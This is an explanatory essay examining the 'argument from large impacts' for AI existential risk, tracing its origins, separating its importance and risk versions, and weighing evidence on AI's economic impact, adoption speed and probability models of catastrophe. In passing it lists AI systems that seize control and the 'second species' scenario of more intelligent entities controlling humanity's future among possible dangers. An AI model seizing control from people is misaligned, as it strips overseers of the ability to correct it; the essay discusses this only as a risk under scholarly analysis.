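# The argument from large impacts: does a technology that transforms the world carry a risk of catastrophe?

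## What the argument says and where it came from

The argument from large impacts is that artificial intelligence will change the world a great deal, and very large changes make very large harms more likely, so AI may lead to catastrophe even if nobody can say how. Unlike most other arguments that AI is dangerous, it is based on the size of the change rather than a particular route to disaster, such as machines that pursue goals their makers never intended or weapons that AI makes easier to invent.

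Its current wording comes from Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, who gave two premises:

1. Relative to the scale of human society, AI development "will have very large impacts"
2. "Large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks"

Grace and Young stated no conclusion for this argument, though some other entries in their list have one. For example, the entry on "catastrophic tools", which concerns dangerous non-AI technologies that AI might help people develop, ends with the statement that AI development poses an existential risk. For large impacts, readers have to infer the conclusion from the title of the list. The closest Grace and Young came to giving a supporting reason was in a caption under a picture of replicas of Columbus's ships, where they wrote that events with large consequences for many aspects of life are "arguably more likely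 to have catastrophic consequences". This mostly restates the second premise.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's influence over its own future. A catastrophe is any harm on the scale of human society as a whole, whether or not it is existential. The difference matters because the second premise is only about "large risks". A world war that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would probably recover from it. Someone could therefore accept both premises and deny that AI is an existential risk. To reach that conclusion, a defender would have to add that some of the extra risk is existential, and Grace and Young do not argue for that.

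The word "generally" in the second premise shows that the argument is heuristic. It relies on a rule of thumb that holds often but not always, so it supports its conclusion without proving it, just as dark clouds are a reason to expect rain. AI Impacts' 2024 overview page *Is AI an existential risk to humanity?* lists the large impacts of AI under evidence that points to no specific scenario, and describes them as "heuristically indicative of risk". The only other item under that heading is a survey of expert opinion.

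AI Impacts is a research project on the future of AI, based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started it in 2014. To make the list of ten arguments, Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart collected what they considered different lines of reasoning, wrote a summary and a few counterarguments for each, and searched for quotations from people who had discussed them favourably.

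### From a talk in 2018 to a list in 2024

The reasoning is older than the list, and it began as an answer to a different question. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, asked whether the effective altruism movement had good grounds for its growing interest in AI. He was speaking at a London conference of the movement, whose members try to work out where money and careers do the most good. He began with an argument he called "AI is a big deal", which has three premises. The first is that effects that carry forward to future generations matter more, ethically, than effects on today's world alone. The second is that technology will probably make the future very different from the present, as it has made the present very different from the world of a thousand years ago. The third is that AI stands out among the technologies likely to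 bring especially large changes. The conclusion is that work on AI offers a very good way to shape the future.

Garfinkel set the argument out in order to criticise it. He found all three premises plausible and doubted that the conclusion followed from them.

A few months later, Richard Ngo named the argument in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (Ngo, 2019). He wrote it after a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system able to do most of the intellectual work that humans can do. He had noticed how much the participants' reasons for concern varied, and he sorted them into six arguments, roughly from the most specific to the most general, ending with the "argument from large impacts". Ngo wrote that AGI seems likely to have a very large impact, even though it is very uncertain what AGI will look like, and that research into how to direct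 that impact could be very valuable.

Ngo gave a weak and a strong version of the argument. The weak version, for which he referred to Garfinkel's talk, is that AGI will bring economic change at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution, and so will affect the long-term course of history. The strong version is that AGI will make humans the second most intelligent species on the planet. Humans control much of the world because of their intelligence, so entities that are much more intelligent will probably end up controlling humanity's future unless someone finds a reliable way to prevent it.

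The two versions have little in common beyond the heading. The strong version depends on a claim about what intelligence does for the species that has the most of it, so unlike the weak version, it specifies a mechanism. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) therefore treats the strong version as a separate argument, now called the "second species argument". Ngo came to a similar view. In a note he later added to the Alignment Forum copy of his post, he wrote that his views had "shifted significantly" and that he now saw the strong version and three other items on his list as facets of the second species argument. The note does not mention the weak version, which is the one still called the argument from large impacts.

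It has been hard to find anyone who holds this argument. *Request for AI risk quotes*, an appeal for help while Grace, Young and Hart were gathering quotations, listed "Large impacts suggest large risks" among several arguments whose proponents they were "struggling to find", and described it as "a pure argument from size". A June 2024 draft of AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* gives the two premises in their final wording but names no proponents. By August it named one, Ngo. Grace and Young listed him among people who had "favorably discussed" an argument, while AI Impacts used a stronger heading on its wiki, "People who probably endorse this argument". In a footnote, Young estimated an 80% chance that a person listed this way would have endorsed the argument at the time of the quotation.

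That looks too high for this entry. Ngo wrote in his opening paragraph that he did not "necessarily endorse" the arguments he was describing. He added one remark in favour of the weak version, so "favorably discussed" is fair, but "probably endorse" goes further than his text. The argument was passed on by a critic, a cataloguer and a team of compilers, none of whom defended it at length. As a result, its premises have almost no published reasoning behind them and are still mostly untested, though this does not count against the argument's truth.

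People may use this argument partly because the more detailed ones have kept changing. Adamczewski, in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, observed that early writing, especially Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, assumed that very powerful AI would probably arrive through a sudden jump in one system's abilities, and that people have since given several quite different reasons for making AI a priority. Garfinkel warned of "justification drift", in which a community stays interested in AI while its reasons change, and Ngo called this pattern a warning sign of motivated thinking. An argument from size alone survives these changes because it doesn't depend on any particular scenario, which also means that the failure of a scenario can't count against it.

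### Two conclusions under one name

When AI Impacts first wrote the argument up in September 2021, taking the name from Ngo, it gave five steps:

1. The creation of advanced AI will probably have a large impact on the world of its time, compared with other developments.
2. It is therefore more likely than other developments to affect humanity's long-term course.
3. Other things being equal, a development with large effects on the future is more likely to be worth influencing than one with small effects.
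4. Other things might be unequal, chiefly because some developments are easier to influence than others, but AI currently looks possible to influence.
5. So the creation of advanced AI is especially likely to be worth trying to influence.

AI Impacts introduced these five steps as support for the claim that advanced AI poses an existential risk, but none of them mentions danger, and their conclusion is about where to direct effort. They can be called the importance version of the argument, and the two premises from 2024, read with the title of the list, can be called the risk version. The two versions have never been properly separated. Grace and Young's 2024 summary links to the "full wiki page", which is the 2021 page, still marked as incomplete. Young edited that page on August 13, 2024, the day the list came out, and it still contains the five steps.

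Neither conclusion follows from the other, as two invented cases show. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid with a one in a hundred chance of hitting the Earth, too heavy to deflect and too destructive to shelter from. It is an existential risk, but trying to influence it is pointless. Now suppose engineers invent a cheap source of clean energy that nobody can use to cause harm, and a few decisions this year will determine whether poor countries get it within a decade or a century. Those decisions are well worth influencing, even though the invention poses no existential risk.

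The versions support each other if one adds the belief that people can reduce the risk from AI, which Garfinkel questioned. A person who holds that belief, and also believes that AI is an existential risk, has a strong reason to think AI worth influencing.

### Does size make AI worth influencing?

Garfinkel objected that a technology can have large effects without giving anyone leverage over the long-term future. He defined leverage as the ability to find something that could turn out more than one way, and whose outcome will last far into the future and be foreseeably good or bad. He argued that long-term importance may be necessary for leverage but is not sufficient. Electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel all transformed the world, but it is very hard to imagine what anyone early in their development could have done to have a lasting and foreseeably good effect. He asked his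 audience to picture an Englishman in 1780 who wants industry to turn out well for people living today, and it is not clear that such a person could have done much.

A questioner replied that AI is different in kind, because it is a machine for solving problems. Garfinkel partly agreed. He thought that people might, over a very long time, hand more and more responsibility to automated systems until they could not take it back, and that this would be a turning point. But he did not expect it soon, and if the handover took a thousand years, he doubted that work done today could do much to shape it. He added that he was far from certain.

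Ngo replied to the objection with a guess that AI will develop faster than the Industrial Revolution did, so fewer people will hold power during the transition and its long-term effects will be easier to influence. This reply has some merit. The Englishman of 1780 faced thousands of mill owners, inventors and investors, none of whom decided much alone. If a handful of companies and governments decide how a technology develops, a law or a change of policy in a few places can alter its course.

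The reply meets only half of the objection. Garfinkel's leverage requires foresight as well as influence, and concentrating power doesn't help anyone foresee which choices will look good in two hundred years. Speed may even make foresight harder, since it leaves less time to learn from mistakes. Another entry in Grace and Young's list, "loss of control via speed", relies on the premise that faster change reduces people's ability to meaningfully control events. That premise and the reply could both be true if a few people at the centre gained influence while everyone else lost it. The transition would then offer high leverage only to those few and to whoever could reach them.

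AI Impacts raised further objections to its own five steps. On its 2021 page, it concedes that the argument is heuristic and not strictly true, and that it is unclear how true it is. The rule that bigger things are more valuable to influence works well for dismissing trivial matters, such as spending half an hour choosing a flavour of jam. It works much worse for choosing between work on AI and work on better-functioning institutions, because both causes are vaguely big and one person's effect on either is likely to be tiny. "Influencing developments" may also be a poor description of the most valuable actions, as it leaves out many that do not respond to what others are doing.

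The most damaging of these objections concerns the fourth step, which treats ease of influence as a test that AI either passes or fails. AI Impacts noted that ease of influence matters as much as the stakes do and belongs in the calculation as a quantity. The page gives no formula, but a simple one shows the point. If *S* is the difference in value between a good and a bad outcome, and *p* is the amount by which a year of work raises the chance of the good one, the expected value of that work is *S* × *p*. Suppose the stakes in AI are ten times those in some other cause, but a year of work shifts the odds by one in a million for AI and by one in ten thousand for the other. A year of work on the other cause then has ten times the expected value, but the five steps would still favour AI because both causes "look tractable" and AI has the larger stakes.

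So the importance version establishes that AI is among the causes worth examining, but it cannot rank AI above the others. Garfinkel remained fairly optimistic about work on AI safety and governance, for reasons that went beyond the size of AI's impact. He saw plausible ways to help, and he estimated in 2018 that fewer than a hundred people were doing such work with the very long term in mind. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), a later interview, reports in its introduction that he still counted this work among the best ways to improve the long-term future, though he thought the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny.

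The leverage objection does not apply to the risk version, because a technology, like the asteroid, can endanger people who cannot steer it. The risk version does require a definite sense in which the impact of AI will be large, and some reason to believe that large impacts bring large harms.

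## What counts as a large impact

In the first premise, Grace and Young compare the impact of AI with "the scale of human society" but do not say what to measure. A change can be large in at least four ways: how much it alters people's lives, how many areas of life it reaches, how fast it comes, and how hard it is to reverse.

A change is often large in one respect but not in others. Nuclear weapons transformed relations between great powers but left farming and schooling much as they were. The lockdowns of spring 2020 closed schools and offices across much of the world within weeks, but most reopened within two years. The QWERTY keyboard layout dates from the 1870s and is now almost impossible to replace, but very little depends on it.

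In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) drew on economic history to build a scale of impact. They called a technology transformative only if it could lead to "practically irreversible change", meaning change that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo. Above that minimum, a technology's level on the scale depends on how broad and extreme the change is.

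| Level | What changes | Past examples | AI that might reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Mass surveillance, swarms of armed drones |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life, with a general rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Language models that people instruct in ordinary words |
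| Radically transformative | The basic measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that can do most economically relevant tasks |

Electricity is on the middle level. It is a general-purpose technology, used across the economy and leading to many further inventions, but unlike the Industrial Revolution, it did not sharply change the long-run trends in measures of human progress. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plotted average economic output and war-making capacity over roughly four thousand years, and both curves turn sharply upward with industrialisation.

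AGI has the potential to reach the top level because it could do a large share of economically relevant tasks. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that human-level AI could plausibly reach that level by itself, or that many narrower systems could together. They acknowledged that some people would doubt whether even human-level AI could match the impact of the Industrial Revolution.

They left speed out of the scale and listed it as an open question. They suggested that AI might have effects as large as those of electricity in much less time, because it works with computers and networks that already exist. Employers would then have less time to find new work for the people it displaced.

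### One technology or many?

The term "AI" covers chess programs, spam filters, face recognition, self-driving cars and chatbots. Grace and Young objected that a bundle of technologies this large can be expected to have large impacts simply because it is large. AI Impacts had raised the same problem in 2021 by asking what counts as one development, which could be modern science or a small change to a single algorithm. The more things people lump together, the bigger the development, so it is unclear what it means to call a development especially big.

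In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) called AI an "umbrella term" and wrote that its broad and varied use makes it hard to discuss the effects on productivity coherently. They therefore considered only generative AI, which produces text, images, computer code and other material. They still found the marks of a general-purpose technology: wide adoption, a stream of further inventions, and continual improvement. They also classed generative AI with the compound microscope as an invention that makes research more efficient. But they thought it too early to say whether it would noticeably raise productivity growth across the economy.

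The objection is weaker when the parts of a bundle improve together. Wooden products have an enormous combined effect on the world, but making better chairs doesn't improve paper production. A single language model can translate, write software and draft contracts, and a better model may do all three better. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone described AI as an underlying method that leads to a cluster of technologies, and this shared method is a good reason to count at least the general-purpose models as one technology.

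Bundling is a more serious problem for the importance version of the argument, in which AI Impacts compared AI with "other developments", because the result depends on how one groups them. AI may look bigger than vaccines, but it can't be bigger than modern science if it is part of modern science. The risk version avoids this problem because it compares AI with human society as a whole.

The total risk from a broad category of technologies does not show which of them are dangerous. If a hundred unrelated technologies each had a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. That risk would be real, but it would not come from giving the technologies a single name, and the total would give no reason to single out any one of them. Similarly, a large risk from "AI" would not show whether to worry about chatbots,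 drones or spam filters.

### Compared with what?

Grace and Young illustrated their objection with electricity. Suppose that every power station stopped for good tomorrow. Hospitals, water pumps, refrigerators and banks would fail, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone judged that an attempt to eliminate electricity now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life. Compared with that, continuing to produce electricity has an enormous impact. If large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks, electricity producers should be a worrying source of risk, but Grace and Young pointed out that people do not consider them an existential risk for this reason.

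Grace and Young offered this as an example of bundling, but it is persuasive mainly because of its baseline, the situation to which we compare a technology's effects. Here the baseline is a catastrophe, a world whose electricity has just stopped, and the producers' "impact" consists of preventing it.

AI Impacts asked whether the impact of AI should be measured against a world that has no AI at all or one that stays similar to today's forever. It called both scenarios highly unlikely, and asked why the difference between either of them and a world with AI should matter to anyone deciding whether to influence AI.

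Neither of the AI Impacts pages contains a reply, but a defender could restrict the argument to changes from the present, leaving out dependence on something already in place. Continued electricity production would then have almost no impact, because tomorrow's supply would be much like today's. Shutting the power stations would have a huge impact, and it would be dangerous. Advanced AI would also be a change from the present, so the first premise would still apply to it. This baseline isn't arbitrary, because people have built their laws, safety rules and habits around the world as it is, and those are most likely to fail when conditions become very different.

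The reply deals with the case of the electricity producers, but it measures impact against a present that keeps changing. If AI systems run most hospitals and power grids in 2050, their continued operation will count as no impact, just when their failure would do the most harm. Dependence on a technology can itself be a danger, and a defender who leaves it out of "impact" needs another argument to account for it.

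Measuring from the present also credits AI with changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose average income would double over the next thirty years without further progress in AI, and triple with it. Income would be three times what it is today, but AI would have made people only 50% richer than they would otherwise have been. Estimating AI's contribution therefore requires forecasting a world in which AI stopped improving. Such a world may be as unlikely as AI Impacts said, but that alone doesn't make it useless as a baseline. Economists estimate the effect of a tax by modelling an economy without it, even when nobody expects the government to abolish it. But people with different forecasts will get different estimates of the same technology's impact.

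A definition that measures impact by change from the present also needs a time limit. A technology that transforms society over three centuries may change very little within any one person's working life, and each generation has time to adjust. Much of the current disagreement about AI's impact is about how quickly it will happen.

### Years or decades?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI will change society slowly. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a "normal" technology can still have a large impact. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products and from the adoption of those products by people and organisations. The effects on society come mainly with adoption, which is often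 slow.

Narayanan and Kapoor examined about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice, which helps to explain why institutions are cautious. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, as electricity's did, because organisations have to change how they work before they gain much.

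The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that this evidence came from the most conservative users, whereas the most aggressive ones will set the pace. It said few doctors had waited for their hospitals to buy a good sepsis tool, and cited a study which found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions. The group also rejected hours of use as a measure of importance, because an official could get a country's tariff rates from a chatbot in a single session.

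The survey figures on the two sides are compatible, because a doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot once a month counts as a user even if the hospital runs exactly as before. The rapid uptake by individuals that such figures show does not establish that organisations are rebuilding themselves around AI at the same pace.

The AI Futures Project's stronger argument is that the adopters who matter most are AI companies themselves, governments and the military. AI companies are skilled users under little regulation, and they can use their models to speed up the research that produces the next models. The group expected this to become a self-reinforcing loop within two to ten years, and expected the resulting systems to be able to overcome many of the obstacles that slow adoption elsewhere. This argument does not depend on hospitals or factories changing first. Narayanan and Kapoor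 thought progress in methods mattered less because benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, but using AI inside a laboratory or an army is also deployment.

Proponents of the slower view have since taken this possibility more seriously. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, that they take the automation of AI research seriously and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they still held that human and organisational change will limit the pace more than capability does. They also saw a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended work. In their own tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced.

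An example from medicine by Kapoor and colleagues shows how much the slower view depends on institutions. AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years, so they asked how regulators could make testing faster. If regulators can do that, the delay is a policy choice as well as a limit on AI, and the timetable of decades becomes less certain.

Both sides accept some form of the first premise. In a July talk to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called AI transformative "on the scale of the industrial revolution". That is the top level of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale, one above electricity. The AI Futures Project expects at least as large a change, and much sooner. Both could agree that AI will change most important areas of life at least as much as electricity did. They disagree about whether this will take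 decades or a few years, and Grace and Young's wording covers either timescale.

The main question is whether AI can speed up its own development enough to break the historical pattern. Narayanan himself said that his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by AI systems improving their successors.

### What AI can do and how much has changed

The clearest signs of acceleration come from inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps, complete work from the company's researchers without help. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed,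 so the rise may partly reflect researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

The agents' abilities were also uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents failed three quarters of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running finished models. OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement, but they credited the company's coding agent, Codex, with helping to produce key insights behind a recent model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Codex's help with those insights is some evidence against a fixed barrier between checkable tasks and open-ended research.

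The Rundown AI reported that METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. It did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

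The wider economy has changed much less. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper completed mostly in June, found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. Spending on data centres had climbed sharply and pushed up the price of memory chips. The effects on jobs and overall productivity growth looked small, and a recent rise in productivity probably had causes older than generative AI. American productivity grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), which is not unusual by post-war standards.

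FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that since generative AI arrived, the sector's productivity growth has been well above both its own past rate and the rate for the whole economy. The timing fits an effect of AI, but timing alone can't establish the cause.

A rise in productivity throughout the economy is a key sign of the middle level on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale, and the United States has not clearly had one. This does not refute the first premise, which is a prediction. It also does not settle the dispute over speed, since both sides would expect AI companies to change before hospitals and factories do. Comparing successive generations of AI would give better evidence. If organisations limit how fast AI spreads, adoption in hospitals, courts and factories should stay slow even as the models improve. If the AI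 Futures Project is right, each stronger generation should spread through them faster than the last.

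## Whether large impacts raise the chance of catastrophe

The second premise is that large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks. This can be true even if the chance remains very low. If the size of a technology's impact raised its chance of causing a catastrophe from one in a billion to one in ten million, the chance would be a hundred times higher, but hardly anyone would change their plans.

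One reader of Grace and Young's list commented on the AI Impacts blog that its main weakness was its failure to separate "existential risk is possible" from "is likely". Most disputes this reader had heard were about whether the risk is below 20% or above 50%. On the forum LessWrong, where people could vote on the list's arguments, another reader wanted to ask what probability of catastrophe a person would reach from each argument alone, with options from 0.01% to 90%.

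For a single technology, the premise is close to a truism. Any catastrophe is itself a very large impact, so learning that a technology's impact will be large rules out many harmless futures and none of the catastrophic ones. If P(C) is the probability that the technology causes a catastrophe and P(L) is the probability that its impact is large, then

P(C given L) = P(C) / P(L)

which can never be lower than P(C). Suppose someone gives AI one chance in ten of transforming society and one in a thousand of causing a catastrophe. If they become certain of the transformation, they should raise the chance of catastrophe to one in a hundred. Someone who already thought the transformation 90% likely should move only from 0.1% to 0.11%. In both cases the answer depends on the original one in a thousand, which has to come from somewhere else. Enormous benefits are large impacts too, so they become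 more likely by the same factor.

### When the bigger technology is the more dangerous one

Comparing two technologies takes more than this truism. An illustration with invented numbers shows when the larger one is riskier. Let a technology's net effect on the world be a single number, positive for good and negative for harm. Suppose it follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean *m* (the expected benefit) and spread *s* (the standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the effect is). If a catastrophe is any effect below −10, its probability is

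Φ((−10 − *m*) / *s*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

| Invented technology | *m* | *s* | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.5 | 1 | Practically zero |
| Ten times larger | 5 | 10 | 7% |
| A hundred times larger | 50 | 100 | 27% |
| Large but predictable | 30 | 10 | 0.003% |

If *m* and *s* keep growing in proportion, the chance of catastrophe approaches 31%, because the fixed threshold of −10 matters less and less. But a technology with *m* = 30 and *s* = 10 is far less likely to cause a catastrophe than one with *m* = 5 and *s* = 10, even though it will probably change the world more. The chance rises only if *s* grows by a larger proportion than *m* + 10. The premise therefore holds when uncertainty grows in proportion to the size of the impact, but it can fail when the expected benefit grows faster than the uncertainty.

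The predictable technology is still riskier than the modest one, so the premise holds in that comparison, with a chance of catastrophe of about one in thirty thousand. Whether that chance is negligible depends on the harm. A government might reasonably ignore it for a recession but not for extinction.

The bell curve assumes that outcomes are symmetric and that extreme results are very rare. A curve with the same mean and standard deviation but fatter tails (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom) puts the predictable technology's risk at about 0.3%, a hundred times higher, and gives even the modest one a risk of about 0.02%. The four technologies keep their order, but their risks change greatly, and nobody has the data to say which curve fits AI. Using one number for the net effect also lets benefits cancel harms, which makes sense for a recession but not for extinction.

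### Why uncertainty might grow with size

A technology that reaches many areas of life has many effects, and whether they add up to a large uncertainty depends on how closely they are linked. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), cites a result from the theory of random walks. If *n* independent steps are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the typical distance of their sum from zero grows only with the square root of *n*. Expected benefits grow in proportion to *n*.

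A hundred independent copies of the modest technology would have a combined *m* of 50 but an *s* of 10, and the chance of catastrophe would be about one in a billion. If all hundred succeeded or failed together, *s* would be 100 and the chance would be 27%. Even a correlation of 0.1 between every pair would give an *s* of about 33 and a chance of about 3.5%.

AI's harms seem more likely to be linked than independent, because a flaw in a general-purpose model may appear in all of its uses at once. Even if they were independent, a wide range of uses would still be dangerous when no benefit can offset the harm, because each separate way of causing extinction adds to the total risk.

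Uncertainty also grows when change is faster. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argued that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. They estimated that this would require total research effort to rise about 600-fold over the decade. Even after raising the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they thought such rapid progress was more likely than not.

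To show what such a decade would be like, they imagined the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

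The danger comes from technology speeding up while human thought, elections and the negotiation of treaties do not. MacAskill and Moorhouse compared this to a century of normal technological progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Some decisions would also be hard to reverse. A ruler with a loyal automated army might never have to give up power, and the first country to claim resources in space could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. Institutions that learn by trial and error would have little time to learn and could not undo some of their mistakes.

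This mechanism would make *s* grow faster than *m*, but it doesn't show that fast progress is more dangerous overall. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected fast progress to raise the annual risk of global catastrophe for many years, but they said explicitly that they were not arguing it would be worse than progress at the usual rate. These positions are compatible because faster progress gets through the same developments in fewer years. A risk of 0.1% a year for a hundred years adds up to about 9.5%, almost the same as a risk of 1% a year for ten years.

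In the economic model in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), faster technological development may raise the risk per year in the short run, but it shortens the time spent at each dangerous stage. It also makes people richer sooner, and richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. According to the abstract of their 2025 version (reprinted in Marginal Revolution, *Existential Risk and Growth*, 2025), the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero "and may easily be high" if any risky technology already exists.

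They noted an important exception for transition risk, the danger of trying out new technologies, as opposed to state risk, the continuing danger of living with something like a nuclear arsenal. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they wrote that faster growth does increase transition risk if the hazard is "strictly convex in the rate of experimentation", which means that doubling the pace more than doubles the yearly danger. The story of the twenty-minute missile crisis is a reason to expect this, since a president with a tenth of the time may make far more than ten times as many fatal mistakes. If the yearly risk in the example above were 2% for ten years, the total would be about 18%, nearly double.

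Other work does little to settle which case applies. In one model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), faster growth raises the yearly chance of extinction if AI does nothing to limit existential risk. But the model assumes this link between growth and extinction, so it shows what follows from something like the second premise without testing it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives roughly even odds that faster science could reduce existential risk, partly because scientists are likely to turn to solutions once a danger becomes obvious. It finds only weak evidence that faster science makes extinction meaningfully more likely. This counts against the premise as a general rule, though researchers can respond only to dangers they have some warning of.

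### The argument from rapid and dramatic change

An undated blog post, *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger*, builds speed into the argument itself and tries to assume as little as possible about where the danger comes from:

1. AI is likely to change every aspect of life on Earth, bringing more change in a short time than there has been since the dawn of the human species.
2. Rapid and dramatic change is hard to steer precisely, particularly when it involves very novel technology and many powerful parties whose interests may conflict.
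3. So it is possible that the change will be extremely out of line with human flourishing.

The opening premise is much bolder than Grace and Young's. It requires AI to outdo farming, writing and industry together, and someone who expects AI to match the Industrial Revolution could reject it. The claim about steering is more plausible, and it improves on the second premise by giving a reason why big changes might go badly. But a change that people can't steer precisely may still turn out well. A driver on an icy road may be unable to stop at an exact spot but still easily stay out of the ditch. The argument also needs the premise that the acceptable outcomes are a narrow target, and the post doesn't argue for this.

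The post's conclusion is so weak that it needs little support from the premises. The post takes no position on how likely extinction is and treats debates about exact probabilities as a distraction. However, its title calls the danger "nontrivial", which requires showing more than that the danger is possible. Its practical advice is better supported. It recommends peace, the rule of law, a deep understanding of the technology, and governments and companies able to respond sensibly to surprises. These would help against almost any danger, so readers can accept them without knowing which one to expect.

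The economist Robin Hanson thinks this kind of reasoning would give people grounds to fear every fast change, not just AI. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, a 2023 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that human values have always changed along with technology and the economy. If economic change becomes more than fifty times faster, he argued, people will soon share the world with descendants whose values are very different from theirs, even without AI. In his view, past generations would have voted against most of the changes ahead of them if they had foreseen them.

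Hanson's objection works against anyone who counts a drastic change of values as a catastrophe in itself. It works less well against a fear of extinction, as a commenter on his post pointed out. A change in human values also isn't a loss of humanity's influence over its future, because the people with the new values would still be human. But a defender of the argument has to describe something particular about AI to explain why it threatens extinction or loss of control when ordinary cultural change does not.

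The general argument may add little to an estimate that already covers specific dangers. MacAskill and Moorhouse listed several, including AI systems that seize control, engineered pathogens, swarms of armed drones and permanent dictatorship. Someone who has estimated the risk from each of these shouldn't add more risk because AI's impact would be large, since these dangers are part of that impact. Grace and Young acknowledged in a footnote that the arguments on their list often don't describe independent scenarios or use independent evidence.

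Estimates for named dangers leave out the dangers nobody has thought of. MacAskill and Moorhouse included a category of "unknown unknowns" and suggested that most future technologies might be ones nobody has yet imagined. They observed that even someone trying hard in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the century's main challenges. If a person's estimates for the named dangers come to 4%, the general argument is a reason to put the total somewhat higher. It doesn't determine how much higher, and unforeseen discoveries may protect people as well as threaten them.

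### The butterfly effect

Grace and Young's other objection is that minor changes often have large effects too. For example, a butterfly's wingbeat can eventually alter the path of a hurricane. If large impacts are dangerous, they argue, then even leaving the house might be too risky.

In 2000 James Lenman used this worry to argue against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, he reasons that many acts affect which people will come to exist, directly or through a long chain of causes. Those people go on to affect everything after them, so the consequences anyone can foresee are "a drop in the ocean". If only actual consequences matter, almost nobody can tell whether they are acting rightly.

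Greaves gave the example of helping an old lady across the road. The delay slightly changes other people's movements, and some of them will conceive a child that day. If they conceive a few seconds earlier or later, they will almost certainly have a different child, who will live a different life and have different descendants. Greaves argued that these effects don't fade, because the number of people affected grows with each generation, and that they don't cancel out, because the sum of many independent effects tends to drift further from zero.

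Her own answer is to compare what a person has reason to expect from each choice. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but walking past her might do so just as plausibly. A person with no reason to think either more likely should give them equal probability, and the two possibilities then cancel out when the expected values of the choices are compared.

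Lenman objected that this relies on a principle of indifference, which tells people to treat possibilities as equally likely when they have no evidence favouring any of them. Applied without limits, the principle contradicts itself. For a book of unknown colour, the principle gives red a chance of one half if the options are red and not red, but only a quarter if they are red, blue, green and yellow. Greaves replied that some restricted version must be right, because doctors and scientists depend on similar reasoning when they interpret medical trials, and that it clearly applies to matched pairs of stories like those about the dictator.

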